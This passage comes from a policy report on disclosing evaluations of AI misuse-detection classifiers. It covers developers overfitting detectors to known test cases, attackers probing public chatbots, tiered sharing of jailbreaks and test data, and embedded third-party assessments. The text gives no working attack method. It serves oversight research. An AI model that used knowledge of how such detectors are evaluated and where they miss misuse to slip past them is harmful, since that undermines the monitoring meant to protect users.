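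Developers can also tune a detector to the report. If every report uses the same 200 biological cases, a developer under pressure to improve will eventually train on something very close to them, and recall will rise without much benefit to anyone. This is a good reason to keep test cases secret. techUK (2024), a trade association, noted that the UK institute would keep the details of its methods confidential "to prevent manipulation" and publish only selected results. Readers can interpret results without seeing the individual cases, but not without knowing how the evaluator chose and labelled them.

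The risk of identifying users comes mainly from small counts and example conversations. If a table shows two accounts flagged for malware in Maltese, people who know the companies working in that language may guess whose they are. An evaluator can merge small groups or give ranges. Real conversations are harder to anonymize, and for most purposes a report can do without them.

Keeping the data secret does harm too, because customers have to take the developer's word that a new classifier is as robust as the old one, and so do regulators without powers to demand the data. Errors also last longer when nobody outside can look for them. Trujillo and colleagues could find the mismatches in the DSA figures only because the platforms had to publish both sets.

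Secrecy also may not keep much from serious attackers, who can test a public chatbot themselves, as the Government Accountability Office's staff did, and have strong reasons to spend time on it. Most customers don't have such reasons, so withholding a detector's overall weaknesses may do more to keep them uninformed than to stop a determined attacker. The argument for disclosure is weaker for a specific attack method that works today, because casual misusers could copy it from the report without doing any testing.

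A reasonable compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail:

| Reader | What they would get |
|---|---|
| The public | Recall by broad category with intervals, false-positive rates, precision over a range of prevalences, units, label sources, hours of red-teaming and a log of changes |
| Customers, under a confidentiality agreement | Thresholds, figures by language and by kind of harmless request, and expected alarms for traffic like theirs |
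| Regulators and outside assessors | Recall by attack technique, working jailbreaks, test cases, and samples of flagged and unflagged conversations |

Some items in the last row could move to the first after a delay. Once a developer has fixed a weakness, describing it does less harm and lets outsiders check the fix. The same technique may still work on another company's model, however.

The AI Security Institute suggests that developers share their full justification with relevant third parties and publish a version, redacted if necessary. The EU code similarly provides for detailed reports to the AI Office and shorter public summaries. GovAI also lists two related publications. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, covers what models can do, so detectors would need a counterpart. The other, from September 2026, argues for *embedded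 assessments*, which can go deeper into risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices.

Detectors are good candidates for embedded assessment because most of the missing evidence is inside the company. An assessor with access to the company's systems could confirm that the threshold in use matches the one in the report and run a test set the developer has never seen. They could also draw a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how much misuse the detector misses, without any of those conversations leaving the company. Outsiders cannot make that estimate from published figures, however detailed.

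Access doesn't guarantee independence, however. A company may choose and pay its assessor, decide which systems the assessor can examine, and redact the findings. An assessor can reduce this problem by listing what it asked for and didn't get, and saying whether the redactions change its conclusions. If it isn't allowed to disclose even that, readers should give the assessment much less weight.

Experience with the DSA is a reason for modest expectations. The largest platforms must undergo an independent audit every year, and KPMG (2026), an accounting firm, finds that the results are steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting "remain challenging". Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a different kind of outside check, a certified body that hears EU users' disputes about content that platforms removed and potentially violating content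 that they left up. It can therefore find both false alarms and misses, using labels that the platform didn't supply. Its cases come from people who chose to complain, though, so its results can't replace a random sample.

A company that withholds a figure can still report when it measured the figure, on how many cases, and who outside the company has seen the result. None of these details helps an attacker, and they let a customer distinguish a confidential figure from one the company never measured.
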